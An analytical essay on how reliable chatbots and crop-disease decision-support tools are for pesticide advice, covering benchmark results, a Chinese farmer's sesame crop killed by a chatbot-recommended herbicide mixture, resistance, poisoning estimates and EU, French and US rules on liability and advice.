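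Wyckhuys (2025), in *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek about non-chemical ways to control nine pests, weeds and diseases, including potato late blight. Both chatbots made up control agents or references. DeepSeek listed more options, and its efficacy figures for the field closely followed those for the laboratory.

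Wyckhuys treats this consistency as a strength and used only DeepSeek for the questions about diseases and weeds. But a chatbot that made up its field results by cutting its laboratory results by a fifth would be just as consistent. For individual control methods, the two chatbots' field figures were almost unrelated, so at least one chatbot must often have been far off.

DeepSeek generated a figure of 90–93% for the field effectiveness of plant extracts and combined preventive measures against diseases including potato blight. A farmer who believed that figure might decide not to use fungicide against late blight.

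In GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, four extension scientists put 24 questions about weeds to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and ExtensionBot, which is meant to use only extension material. They scored each answer from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). ChatGPT came first with 60% of the available points, and the others got 51–56%. ChatGPT averaged 1.8 points per answer, just below "good", so its score doesn't mean that 40% of its answers were wrong.

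The scores for questions about herbicide labels were much lower, at 43% for ExtensionBot and 19–33% for the other three. Most of these answers were incomplete rather than false. For example, all four chatbots correctly said that farmers can use clethodim against grasses in alfalfa, but left out important limits, such as its failure to control some grasses. One reason may be that the internet is full of old labels, when the only label that matters, according to one of the testers, is the one on the jug.

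DeepSeek's output also contained a more serious error, the claim that metribuzin would control atrazine-resistant pigweed. Both herbicides disrupt the same process in the plant, so weeds that resist one may resist the other. A farmer could make the same mistake with fungicides by switching to a brand that works in the same way as the old one.

Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026) describes a test in which eight chatbots answered ten questions about growing cucumbers. The free version of Gemini and Grok3 did relatively well, while some others gave advice that could have been harmful in local conditions. The educator who rated the answers calls the analysis informal, and ten questions are too few for a reliable ranking.

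According to Fruit Growers News' *AI takes root* (2026), the Penn State researchers concluded that the tools weren't reliable enough for choosing pesticides and application rates. They thought identifying diseases from photos was one of the most practical uses, but the cucumber test doesn't seem to have included photos, and the tests by Sakib and colleagues and in *SAGE* are a reason to be more cautious.

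Penn State recommends its own chatbot, Tilva, which answers only from extension publications and government sources. This should make its advice more relevant to Pennsylvania, but the article gives no score for Tilva on the same ten questions.

A much larger test gave much better results. The Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026) describes AI AgriBench, a set of 416 questions on 31 crops with answers that agronomists reviewed and edited. In the published results (AI AgriBench, *AI-AgriBench*), more than half the systems scored above 90% for accuracy, and several scored above 95%.

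Several things could explain the gap between 95% and GROW's 60%. GROW doesn't give a date or the versions of the chatbots it tested, which may have been older. Its graders also took off points for missing details, while AI AgriBench scores completeness separately from accuracy. AI AgriBench takes its questions from university publications, while GROW's testers imitated farmers, sometimes with spelling mistakes. A chatbot could plausibly be excellent at explaining how late blight spreads but poor at reading a 30-page label.

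Retrieval didn't significantly improve accuracy on AI AgriBench, but it made a big difference in the Ghanaian test. Strong models have already learned the general agronomy in university guides, so retrieving it adds little. A small model is much less likely to have learned which products Ghana currently allows on maize, so retrieval helps more.

### Which models these results describe

| Test | Models | What they had to do | Who or what graded them |
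|---|---|---|---|
| Wyckhuys | ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, mid-2025 | List non-chemical controls for nine pests, weeds and diseases | Wyckhuys, mainly by comparing the two |
| GROW | ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and ExtensionBot, versions not given | Answer 24 weed questions | Four extension scientists |
| Penn State Extension | Eight chatbots, including Grok3 | Answer 10 cucumber questions | One extension educator |
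| AI AgriBench | Many public models and farm advice services | Answer 416 questions | Three language models |
| Singh and colleagues | GPT-4o mini and others, before and after fine-tuning | Answer 1,197 farmers' questions | Comparison with experts' facts |
| *Pezego-HITL* | gpt-5.4-nano and a smaller open model | Advise on 1,240 simulated cases | Another language model, gpt-5.5-pro |
| Sakib and colleagues | 18 models, including Gemini-3-Flash | Answer questions about plant photos | Comparison with reference answers |
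| *SAGE* | Claude Sonnet | Diagnose 290 photos | Comparison with the photo labels |

ChatGPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok3 were released in 2024 or early 2025. Their results can show what kinds of mistakes chatbots make, but not how often a current one makes them. The newest chatbot model in the table is probably gpt-5.4-nano, which isn't a top model even of its own generation. None of the scores comes from a model released in late 2026.

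Newer models should be better at recognising symptoms and reading long pesticide labels. They may improve less at identifying which pesticides are registered locally, because they still need access to an up-to-date list.

### What an accuracy score can hide

An average is a poor guide to rare but dangerous answers. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a share *r* of pesticide questions, the chance that a test of *n* questions finds none is *(1 − r)ⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 ÷ *n*. A test of ten questions that finds no dangerous answers therefore can't rule out a rate of 25%. Even a test of 416 questions can't rule out a rate of 0.7%, which would mean 700 dangerous answers a year from a service that answers 100,000 pesticide questions annually.

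Overall accuracy can also hide diseases that a tool hardly ever recognises. Mahmood, Yu and Anwer (2026) report in *AgriChain* that their fine-tuned model identified 73.1% of 1,000 test photos correctly, but its macro-F1 score was only 0.466. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each disease, so every disease counts equally, however many photos it has.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely. In a test with 90 photos of early blight and 10 of a rare virus, a tool that always answered "early blight" would be 90% accurate, but it would give the wrong answer to every farmer whose crop had the virus. Its F1 score would be 0.95 for early blight and zero for the virus, so its macro-F1 would be about 0.47.

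The benchmark labels used to score these tools can also be wrong. In *AgroGround* (2026), a plant pathologist checked 300 benchmark items, each pairing a photo with the name of a possible problem. The pathologist agreed with the benchmark on 249 of them (83%) and disagreed or couldn't tell on the rest. A tool that always matched the pathologist would therefore score only 83% on these items, and one that scored 95% might partly be reproducing labeling mistakes.

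Using a language model as the grader makes large tests affordable, but the grader may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. If both learned the same outdated dose, for example, the grader will mark it correct. AI AgriBench reduces this risk by giving its three graders an answer that experts have checked. In *Pezego-HITL*, the grading model missed three of the 19 reports that extension officers had corrected. Collis and colleagues found that a language model's scores were similar to agronomists' scores on average, but only weakly or moderately correlated with them. Such a grader can estimate a chatbot's overall performance fairly well and still misjudge individual answers.

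Asking experts which of two answers they prefer doesn't show whether either is right. In *BananaVLM* (2026), five agronomists preferred a model fine-tuned on banana diseases to the original model in 975 of 990 comparisons. But the original model was easy to beat because it often gave no diagnosis and told the farmer to consult an expert.

Most tests also assume that the question contains all the necessary information. A farmer who writes "white spots on my tomatoes, what do I spray?" hasn't mentioned the country, the growth stage or how soon the harvest is, and a good adviser would ask. The University of Illinois's *Benchmarking Research and AI AgriBench* describes MIRAGE, a test based on real conversations between growers and experts, which checks whether a model asks for more details when it needs them. A chatbot that always answers immediately could do well on most other tests and still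 recommend a product that isn't safe to use so close to this farmer's harvest.

Kpodo (2026), in *Beyond the model*, argues that tests should also cover whether farmers can understand and use the advice. This is a sensible addition, but popularity with farmers can't replace a test of accuracy. Collis and colleagues report a survey of more than 800 users of the five chatbots in Kenya and Bihar. The average net promoter score was 60, compared with 26 for other digital farm services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. (This score is the share of users who are very likely to recommend a service minus the share who are unlikely to.)

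The surveyed farmers liked the chatbots, although a third found the information hard to understand. The survey can't show that the advice was correct, because farmers rarely find out that a spray was unnecessary. About 30% of the users had a university degree or similar qualification, so the average farmer might find the chatbots harder to use.

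## What happens when a recommendation is wrong or misapplied?

In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in eastern China, sprayed his sesame with a mixture a chatbot had recommended. The next day the seedlings began to wither and die. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) gives the area as 10 hectares and the estimated loss as 150,000 yuan.

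Wu was sceptical when he first tried the app, but he gradually stopped doubting it over the next year as it gave him sensible answers about when to spray and fertilise. However, a run of good answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose 1% of an app's answers would ruin a crop, and a farmer asks 50 questions a year. The chance of a year without such an answer is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so most farmers would still trust the app at the end of the year.

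### What Wu sprayed

Several English-language reports of the case garbled the names of the chemicals. The story came from Litchi News, a Chinese outlet whose reporter read Wu's conversation with the chatbot. A newspaper in Guangdong reprinted it on 1 August, as 新快报's *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). The chatbot had recommended two herbicides and two insecticides. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* (2026) translates the names correctly, but TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* doesn't:

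| Chinese name | Correct English name | Name in TechRadar | What it kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 高效氟吡甲禾灵 | Haloxyfop-P-methyl | "high-efficiency flupyrimethalin" | Grasses |
| 氟磺胺草醚 | Fomesafen | "flusulfasulfaether" | Broadleaf plants |
| 噻虫嗪 | Thiamethoxam | "thiamethoxazine" | Insects |
| 甲维盐 | Emamectin benzoate | "methyl salt" | Insects |

TechSpot added another mistake by explaining "flusulfasulfaether" as flufenacet, which is a different herbicide.

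Fomesafen probably killed the crop. A local pesticide dealer told Litchi News that it is a broadleaf herbicide for soybean fields and must not be used on sesame, which is also a broadleaf plant. Soybeans survive because they break the chemical down quickly. The chatbot also named fomesafen as the cause when Wu asked what had gone wrong, but that adds little evidence, since it had recommended the herbicide in the first place. None of the reports mentions a laboratory test of the dead plants.

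The two herbicides would make a sensible mixture for soybeans, because one kills grasses and the other kills broadleaf weeds. The chatbot may therefore have recommended a soybean treatment for sesame. The company's customer service said the app had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the web. It promised to look for the source of the error, but Litchi News had heard nothing more by publication.

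It isn't certain which chatbot Wu used. A broadcaster's news report, 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), names Doubao, a popular Chinese app, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* describes the product as not publicly confirmed.

### Which checks would have caught the error?

The simplest check is the product label, which lists the crops a farmer may spray. *常用除草劑之特性與應用*, a Taiwanese guide to herbicides by 蔣 and 蔣, explains that the permitted crops depend mainly on field trials of how well the product works and whether it injures the crop. If a crop isn't on the list, the product may have damaged it in trials, or nobody may have tested it.

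Wu could also have called 12316, Anhui province's public farm advice line, where technicians answer questions about pesticides, or asked a township technician to visit the field. The dealer the reporter consulted knew the answer too. The reports don't mention where Wu bought the herbicide or whether the seller asked what it was for.

Trying the treatment on a test strip first would also have limited the loss, because the damage appeared within a day. Wu estimated his loss at 1.5 yuan per square metre, so killing 100 square metres of sesame would have cost him 150 yuan instead of 150,000. A test strip wouldn't reveal slower damage in time, such as a drop in the number of seeds caused by a herbicide.

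Spraying by drone made the mistake worse. A technician told Litchi News that some other crops can tolerate fomesafen, but only if the farmer aims it at the weeds instead of spraying the whole field. Wu had told the chatbot he wanted to use a drone, and it gave him a plan for spraying from the air.

Wu said he had never noticed the app's small print about checking its answers, and that a reminder with the plan would have prevented the loss. He may be right, but a warning attached to every answer is easy to ignore after a year of good advice. A specific warning that fomesafen isn't for use on sesame would have been much more useful, although a chatbot that could give that warning would probably not have recommended the product.

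### Missed epidemics, wrong doses and bad timing

Most wrong advice about disease would cause damage more slowly. If a system fails to warn of an epidemic, the farmer may not inspect the crop until the disease is well established. Suppose the diseased area triples every five days while it is still small. A farmer who finds it ten days late has nine times as much disease to deal with. The same happens when the warning is correct but the farmer can't spray for ten days because the ground is too wet or the sprayer has broken down.

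There seems to be no published case of a particular farm losing its crop because a decision-support system missed an epidemic. Such losses have almost certainly happened, since Britain's old blight rule gave no warning before about a fifth of outbreaks. They may go unreported because farmers blame the weather.

Needless spraying is even less likely to be noticed, because the crop stays healthy while harms such as resistance and exposure to the chemical build up over years.

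Wrong mixtures and doses can injure the crop directly. *作物藥害的發生與診斷*, an older article by the Taiwanese pesticide researcher 蔣, lists the usual causes as too high a dose, products that don't mix well and changes in how strongly a product acts. For example, an oil in one product can carry more of another product into the leaf. A chatbot that recommends four products for one tank, as Wu's apparently did, has to get the combination right as well as each product.

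Mixing up units is an easy way to get a dose wrong. Chinese farmers measure land in mu, and there are about six mu in an acre. The OECD AI incident monitor's AI-generated summary of Wu's case, *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), turned 150 mu into 150 acres. If a chatbot turned "300 ml per acre" into "300 ml per mu", the farmer would apply six times the correct dose. The opposite mistake would give a sixth of the dose, which might not control the disease.

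Even the right product at the right dose can harm a crop if it is applied at the wrong growth stage. 刘, 李 and colleagues (2022), in *氯氟吡啶酯对不同品种水稻安全性的研究*, tested the herbicide florpyrauxifen-benzyl on 32 rice varieties in pots. They found that 22 varieties were sensitive when sprayed at two to three leaves, but only nine were when sprayed at three to four leaves. Three sensitive varieties also produced fewer grains after treatment, while three tolerant ones showed no significant loss.

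A farmer who asks only whether a herbicide is suitable for rice could get a correct answer and still damage the crop. The adviser also needs to know the variety and how many leaves the plants have. A farmer who gets good advice but sprays two weeks later may need to ask again, because the plants may have more leaves by then.

### When the system behind the advice fails

A model's advice can fail even when the farmer follows it exactly. One common reason is that the model was developed for a different climate, crop varieties or farming practices. In the New Jersey tomato trials, for example, spraying at the original FAST threshold sometimes failed to control disease. The researchers found this on trial plots, so no farmers lost crops.

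Sharing models online makes them easier to use in new places. According to Ramsden and colleagues, the IPM Decisions platform lets farmers outside Denmark use simplified versions of the Danish wheat and barley tools. The platform's team also made four British insect models available in Belgium by adding past Belgian soil temperatures. Local temperatures are necessary, but they don't show whether Belgian insects respond to temperature as British ones do.

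The weather data can also be worse in the new region. Where there are no good weather stations or detailed grids, the platform may have to use stored forecasts on a coarse grid. The model then calculates infection from predicted weather, which may differ from the weather the crop had.

A faulty sensor can cause opposite mistakes in different models. If a humidity sensor got stuck at 85%, a system using the Hutton Criteria, which require 90%, would never warn of potato blight. The Danish septoria model counts every hour at 85% or more as humid, so it would recommend a spray after 20 hours and another about every 11 days until the end of the season. An alert for missing data wouldn't catch the fault, because a stuck sensor still sends readings. Comparing those readings with a nearby station's would reveal it quickly.

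Advice can also become wrong because the pathogen changes. Some systems, such as Prophy, allow longer gaps between sprays on resistant varieties, for example 11 days instead of eight. If a new strain of blight overcomes a variety's resistance, a farmer who follows the longer interval could leave the crop unprotected for three days in every 11. The developers would have to learn about the new strain and change the variety's resistance rating to fix the advice, because the weather calculation would still be correct.

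This kind of maintenance is hard to fund. Ramsden and colleagues list short-term funding among the problems that hold these systems back, because it can end long-term updates and user support. A system can stay online for years without anyone checking its list of varieties.

### Does better advice slow resistance or speed it up?

Fewer sprays should slow the spread of resistance, because each spray leaves the resistant strains to multiply. Spraying less often reduces both the time the pathogen is exposed to fungicide and the overall selection for resistance, according to a Springer Nature Communities post on the meta-analysis of 80 experiments. The risk is greatest with single-site fungicides, which block only one process in the fungus, because a single mutation may be enough to make it resistant.

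But a system that recommends the same product to every farm could cancel this benefit. Suppose one spore in a million is resistant to fungicide A, and farmers can choose between A and three others that work in different ways. Each spray kills 90% of the spores that are sensitive to it, and spores from all the farms mix evenly after each round of spraying.

| Choice of fungicide | Rounds of spraying | Spores resistant to A at the end |
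|---|---|---|
| A quarter of farms use each fungicide | 6 | About 1 in 850 |
| A quarter of farms use each fungicide | 3 | About 1 in 29,000 |
| Every farm uses A | 6 | About half |
| Every farm uses A | 3 | About 1 in 1,000 |

If every farm uses fungicide A, the odds of resistance to it rise tenfold with each round of spraying. If only a quarter of farms use it, the odds rise 3.25-fold, because the products used on the other farms kill A-resistant spores as easily as the rest. With these numbers, a system that cuts spraying from six rounds to three but recommends A to every farm leaves almost as much resistance to A as six rounds in which only a quarter of farms use it.

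The example is simplified, since spores don't mix evenly and resistant strains may grow more slowly. Using four products also selects for resistance to the other three. No study seems to have measured whether a real decision-support system has pushed farms towards one product and sped up resistance. But the experiment with Bayer-branded alerts in Bangladesh showed that advice can shift farmers towards one company's products.

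Advice can also fall behind resistance that already exists. In 2023, the plant protection station in Chongqing, a large municipality in south-western China, had insecticides tested on rice. Its report, 重庆市植物保护站's *2023年农药械试验示范项目通报* (2024), describes clear field resistance to thiamethoxam in planthoppers and recommends rotating or mixing products. A chatbot that had learned from older leaflets might still recommend thiamethoxam on its own. (Wu's chatbot recommended it too, but for sesame, which has different pests.)

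### One error on many farms

Mistakes are more dangerous when many farmers make the same one at once. Suppose 1,000 farms of ten hectares each use the hypothetical system described earlier, which misses a damaging epidemic in 2% of seasons, and each miss costs an extra €280 per hectare. If the misses are independent, about 20 farms are affected each season, and hardly ever more than 35. Together they lose about €56,000 a year.

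Now suppose the farms all rely on the same model and the same weather data, and the misses always happen together. In 49 seasons out of 50, nobody loses anything. In the other season, all 1,000 farms are hit and lose a combined €2.8 million. The average loss is still €56,000 a year, but an insurer that set its premiums by that average could go bankrupt.

The total damage would probably also be higher. A thousand blighted fields release far more spores than 20, and they would threaten farms that don't use the system. When everyone tries to save their crop in the same week, local shops may run out of fungicide. A shared error can also be harder to notice, because a farmer can't spot it by comparing the crop with a neighbour's if the neighbour followed the same advice.

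Farmers who ignore the advice limit this kind of disaster. Over a third of the sprays in the Swiss potato study came earlier than recommended, which wastes some fungicide but means that a missed warning wouldn't leave every grower unprotected. A shared error is also easier to fix, since developers can correct one model for everyone, while an extension service would have to retrain each adviser who had learned the wrong rule.

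Recommendations that seem independent can come from the same source. On the IPM Decisions platform, a farmer can compare several models for one disease, but if they all use the same faulty humidity data, their agreement is little evidence that they are right. Two chatbots with different names may run on the same language model or search the same web page. It is unclear whether other farmers who asked about sesame got the same plan as Wu.

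### How many people do pesticides poison?

Farmers can absorb pesticides through the skin or breathe them in while mixing and spraying, so every unnecessary spray adds to the risk of poisoning. The often-cited estimate of 385 million unintentional poisonings a year comes from a 2020 study by Boedeker, Watts and colleagues, which *BMC Public Health* retracted in 2024.

The journal's editor explains in *Retraction Note* (2024) that the study treated some answers about whether people had ever been poisoned as if they covered a single year, and assumed a one-year period for countries where the surveys gave no time frame. All the researchers disagreed with the retraction. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Retraction Watch's *Journal pulls pesticide article a year after authors engaged lawyer* (2024) notes that the researchers belonged to the Pesticide Action Network, which opposes pesticides,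 and that they describe the critical *Letter to the editor* by Dunn, Reed and Neumann (2021) as coming from CropLife, an industry lobby group.

The retracted figure is still being cited. Retraction Watch counted nearly 300 citations of the study, more than 100 after the journal told the researchers it would retract it. *Outbreak of carbofuran and bifenthrin poisoning in siblings*, a medical case report, quotes the figure as the result of a recent systematic review.

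In September 2026, the same researchers published a higher estimate of 402 to 433 million poisonings a year, including about 11,000 deaths. Their paper, *Worldwide unintentional acute pesticide poisonings* (Boedeker, Watts and colleagues, 2026), draws on 214 articles and World Health Organization death records. They estimate that 46% of the world's 934 million farmers and farm workers are poisoned each year.

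The new study largely answers the objection about time frames. Excluding the four countries with only lifetime figures lowers the estimate from 433.7 million to 431.8 million. Also excluding those with no stated time frame lowers it to 423.5 million.

The definition of poisoning affects the estimate much more. Most of the surveys asked farmers about symptoms such as headache or nausea, which have many other causes. The average rate was 20% in surveys that required at least two symptoms and 50% in those that required only one. Applied to 934 million people, these rates would give about 190 million and 470 million poisonings. The comparison is rough because only seven surveys used the stricter definition, and they differed from the rest in other ways.

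In a randomised experiment that Boedeker and colleagues cite, many farmers reported symptoms whether they had sprayed the insecticide chlorpyrifos or neem, a plant extract that served as the placebo. Many also reported symptoms during a week when they weren't supposed to be exposed to pesticides. Other studies did find more symptoms among people who sprayed than among similar people who didn't.

The estimate also depends heavily on India, which accounts for about 169 million of the cases. Official records, by contrast, probably undercount cases, because many people with mild poisoning never see a doctor. The new figure is best read as a rough estimate of how many farmers feel ill after using pesticides, including mild cases, rather than a count of serious poisonings. It can't show how many cases result from automated advice.

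An advice tool can affect the risk from pesticides through which product it recommends as well as how many sprays. The international code of conduct on pesticides advises small farmers in hot climates to avoid products that need uncomfortable or expensive protective clothing. If a chatbot recommends such a product and adds "wear full protective equipment", the instruction is correct, but many farmers won't be able to follow it.

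### Food, bees and water

Wrong advice can also leave too much pesticide on food. Suppose a residue starts at 4 mg per kilogram and halves every four days, and the legal limit is 0.5 mg per kilogram. The farmer has to wait 12 days after spraying before harvest. If the farmer follows a chatbot's advice to wait only eight days, the food will contain twice the limit. Doubling the dose and waiting the full 12 days would have the same result.

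A residue above the limit won't necessarily make anyone ill, since limits usually include a safety margin, but contaminated food can cause serious poisoning. The medical case report that quoted the retracted figure describes siblings in Saudi Arabia who ate food containing two insecticides, though the case didn't involve an advice tool.

In the Chongqing trials, two insecticides remained on rice leaves ten days after spraying, at levels far above the limit for rice grain. People don't eat the leaves, so this doesn't show that the harvest was unsafe. The tests found no pesticide in the fields' soil or water.

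That is reassuring about those fields, but heavy rain soon after spraying can still wash pesticides into streams. Herbicides can also stay in the soil. TechRadar suggests that Wu could lose the use of his land for a season or longer. This is plausible because fomesafen can persist long enough to injure a sensitive crop planted later.

Thiamethoxam, one of the insecticides in Wu's mixture, is highly toxic to bees, and the EU banned its outdoor use in 2018. Plants take it up and carry it into nectar and pollen, so it can harm bees that visit the flowers later. A tool that checks only whether a product is safe for the crop would miss this risk. None of the reports on Wu's case mentions bees, and his sesame died before it could flower.

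### How often does automated advice cause harm?

Nobody knows how often automated advice damages crops or makes people ill. *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, claims that Wu's case is not isolated but gives no other examples. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the case, but at least two of them go back to Litchi News, so the three are not independent.

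Incident databases depend largely on news coverage, which favours dramatic losses. A farmer who loses 5% of the yield after a late warning probably won't call a journalist, and may not even connect the loss with the advice. There is also no reliable count of how many pesticide recommendations these tools give, so even a complete list of accidents wouldn't be enough to calculate an accident rate.

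Pesticide poisoning shows how far reports can fall short of actual harm. Many countries have poison centres and hospital records, yet Boedeker and colleagues cite a study in which routine local counts of poisonings at work had to be multiplied by up to 71 to correct for underreporting. They attribute such gaps partly to the lack of a legal duty to report and of a central place to send reports. Crop losses from bad advice have the same problems, and a farmer who followed a chatbot may also be embarrassed to admit it.

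People make these mistakes too. In an article that predates chatbots, 蔣 attributes most cases of crop injury in Taiwan to human error. Extension workers did worse than the app in the cassava test, and Koo says extension services often have weak capacity and reach too few farmers. Without a chatbot, many people would therefore rely on a dealer or guess, so a tool that is sometimes wrong could still reduce the total harm.

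The available evidence can't settle this, because there are no comparable error rates for dealers, advisers and chatbots choosing pesticides. Researchers could find out by giving all three the same questions and having agronomists grade the answers without knowing their source. They would need to count dangerous answers separately, since an adviser who often forgets to mention the best time of day to spray poses much less risk than one who occasionally recommends fomesafen for sesame.

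## Who is responsible for bad advice, and which safeguards reduce the risk?

When automated advice damages a crop, the farmer usually bears the loss. The farmer made the final decision, and most providers stress this in their terms of use. A farmer may be able to claim compensation for breach of contract or negligence, but usually has to show that the provider did something wrong and that this caused the loss. Proving fault is especially hard when a model misses an epidemic, because even a good model misses some.

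Users must accept terms that leave them with most of the responsibility when they register on the IPM Decisions platform. Ramsden and colleagues explain that the platform's managers take reasonable care to choose systems from reputable developers. Because few of these systems meet the platform's validation standard, users should, under the terms, gain experience with a system before relying on it over large areas. The terms also include a warning that errors are more likely in conditions the developers never tested.

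Chatbots usually carry a much shorter warning, that AI can make mistakes and users should check the answers.

### Is it fair to tell farmers to check?

Providers have some good reasons for these warnings. They can't see the field, and they can't stop a user from entering the wrong growth stage. Full liability could also end free advice. If one user in 10,000 each year lost a crop worth €5,000, compensation would cost €0.50 per user, more than FarmerChat's yearly budget of about $0.40 per farmer.

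Many farmers use a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask. A company that promotes its tool to these farmers can't reasonably expect them to check every answer with an expert. The standard warning to do so appears with good and bad answers alike, so it doesn't help farmers tell which ones to check.

Developers can often prevent a mistake with less work than users can. If 10,000 farmers each spend ten minutes a year checking whether a product is allowed on their crop, they spend almost 1,700 hours in total. A developer could build the same check into the software once and then keep it up to date.

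The IPM Decisions terms seem fair for the experienced crop managers they address. For a farmer with no adviser, dividing the responsibility would be fairer. The provider would be responsible for what it can check, such as a product's registration, the dose and the wait before harvest, and the farmer for describing the crop correctly and following the instructions.

### The label is binding, whatever the app recommends

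Pesticide law makes the person who sprays responsible for following the label. Regulation 1107/2009, the EU's main pesticide law, requires users to follow the label's conditions. US federal law forbids using a pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label, and China's pesticide regulations forbid using a product on crops its label doesn't cover. A farmer who follows a chatbot's off-label recommendation can therefore lose the crop and be fined.

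Rules on following pesticide labels differ between countries. US law generally lets farmers use less than the labelled dose, or treat an unlisted pest on a listed crop, unless the label forbids it. A chatbot that has learned these exceptions from American websites could recommend pesticide uses that are illegal elsewhere.

Some places also regulate the people who give advice. In California, with a few exceptions, anyone who recommends a pesticide for a particular application on a particular piece of farmland needs a pest control adviser's licence. Applicants must have relevant education and pass exams, and licensed advisers must put their recommendations in writing.

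It is unclear whether an app needs this licence, and no published ruling seems to have settled the question. California's law applies to any "person", including companies, but software can't sit the exam required for a licence. A district-wide blight warning probably isn't a recommendation in this sense, because it doesn't concern a particular property. An app that tells a grower to spray a certain field with a certain product looks much more like one. A cautious company could have a licensed adviser review and sign each recommendation, though this would make the service slower and more expensive.

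### EU law promotes these tools but doesn't test them

The EU's 2009 directive on sustainable pesticide use requires member states to make sure professional users have information and tools for monitoring pests and making decisions. Its principles of integrated pest management include "scientifically sound" warning and forecasting systems where feasible. But the directive doesn't set up an approval process for the tools, and a program that recommends a fungicide doesn't have to pass an official assessment like the one required before the fungicide can be sold in the EU.

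The directive also requires training for advisers, but it defines an adviser as a person who has acquired adequate knowledge. This definition fits an agronomist who uses an app better than it fits the app.

The EU AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring, education, policing and essential services. Crop disease advice isn't on the list, but AI that acts as a safety component in a machine can fall under stricter rules, for example if it stops a robot sprayer when someone walks in front of it. An ordinary farm chatbot mainly has to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI.

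If the EU did classify pesticide advice as high-risk, developers would have to manage risks, keep logs and show that their systems were accurate enough. This would probably prevent some bad advice. It could also close small public services that have trouble paying for routine updates, and leave the market to large companies.

### Will the new EU liability rules pay for a lost crop?

The new EU Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If the technology makes this too hard to prove, a court can presume part of it. Companies can't use a disclaimer to escape liability under the directive.

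However, the directive excludes damage to property that people use only for professional purposes. A field of wheat grown for sale almost certainly falls into this category. The directive also compensates only natural persons, so a farm that operates as a company can't claim. If a faulty app gave dangerous pesticide advice, the results would probably be:

| Damage | Does the directive cover it? |
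|---|---|
| The farmer is poisoned | Yes |
| A customer falls ill from residues on food | Yes |
| Spray kills plants in a neighbour's private garden | Yes |
| A crop grown only for sale dies | No |
| A crop grown partly for the family's own meals dies | Possibly |
| The farmer pays for sprays the crop didn't need | No |

The old directive, from 1985, had a similar exclusion. It covered only property that was meant for private use and that the owner mainly used privately. The new directive is slightly broader and covers property with mixed uses. A family that eats some of its own potatoes might therefore have a claim, but the courts haven't yet decided such a case.

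National law can go further. In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old directive didn't stop countries from applying the same kind of liability to business property. A farmer's chances of compensation may therefore depend on the country. EU rules against unfair contract terms protect only consumers, and a farmer who subscribes to a spray service for the business usually isn't one. Some countries, however, let courts strike out unreasonable terms in contracts between businesses.

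Product liability law can help farmers who are injured. Paul François, a French grain farmer, inhaled fumes from Monsanto's herbicide Lasso in 2004 and later won his case under rules based on the old directive. The courts found the herbicide defective, partly because its label lacked adequate warnings.

It is also unclear whether bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product because the mistake was in the advice, not in the newspaper as an object. Under the new directive, software is a product but information is not. An app that miscalculates a dose therefore has a software defect, but the developer of a chatbot that accurately repeats an outdated leaflet could argue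 that only the information was wrong.

### France separated advice from sales, then changed course

Liability rules deal with mistakes after they happen, while conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent one cause of bad advice, the seller's incentive to sell more. The experiment with Bayer-branded alerts in Bangladesh showed that a seller's name in the advice can change what farmers use.

From 2021, France banned most companies from both selling pesticides and advising farmers on their use. According to *FAQ « Séparation Vente/Conseil »* (2021), a guide from the certification company Certis, a seller couldn't recommend even a biological pesticide or pay another company to give the advice, and an adviser couldn't also work for a seller. The rules also limited shared ownership, though very small companies and those in overseas France had until the end of 2024 to comply.

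Twice every five years, most farmers also had to get "strategic advice", a longer-term plan for protecting their crops. Without it, they couldn't renew the certificate they needed to use pesticides. Organic farms and some farms with an environmental certificate were exempt.

A French law of 11 August 2025 lets pesticide sellers advise farmers again if they get official approval, and makes strategic advice voluntary. Pesticide manufacturers are still banned from advising farmers, except those that make only certain lower-risk products. Sellers will also have to bill separately for advice, according to *Communication destinée aux opérateurs et organismes certificateurs concernés par les agréments* (2025), a notice from the French food directorate (Direction générale de l'alimentation).

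The notice defines advice as any individualised recommendation to an end user to use a pesticide, even if it doesn't name a product, date or dose. Information about how to use a product doesn't count. This definition seems to cover an app that tells one farmer to spray one field, but probably not a general warning for a district. If so, a manufacturer of conventional pesticides couldn't legally offer such an app in France. But the notice doesn't mention software, so this is an interpretation of its general wording.

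The government also drafted a decree to limit conflicts of interest within companies that both sell pesticides and advise farmers. Ministère de l'agriculture's *Décret relatif à la prévention des conflits d'intérêts* would require their strategic advisers to have a suitable qualification or five years' experience. It would also bar these advisers from working in pesticide sales or earning pay based on those sales. Small companies would be exempt from the ban on sales work but not from the rule on pay.

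Eight of the 37 responses to a public consultation in June 2026 called for stronger safeguards. According to the Direction générale de l'alimentation's *Participation du public*, the government responded by narrowing the exemption to companies that can't assign anyone to advice full-time. It refused other changes because they would bring back the separation that parliament had just ended. Companies already approved to give strategic advice would get 12 months to comply.

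One response published by the Ministère de l'agriculture asked for separate accounts, so that profits from pesticides couldn't pay for cheap advice. Another welcomed the change as a return to how things work in practice, with cooperatives and dealers advising their customers. Both have a point. Dealers know the local farms and might visit for free, while an independent adviser charges, but a dealer who gives free advice has to earn the money some other way.

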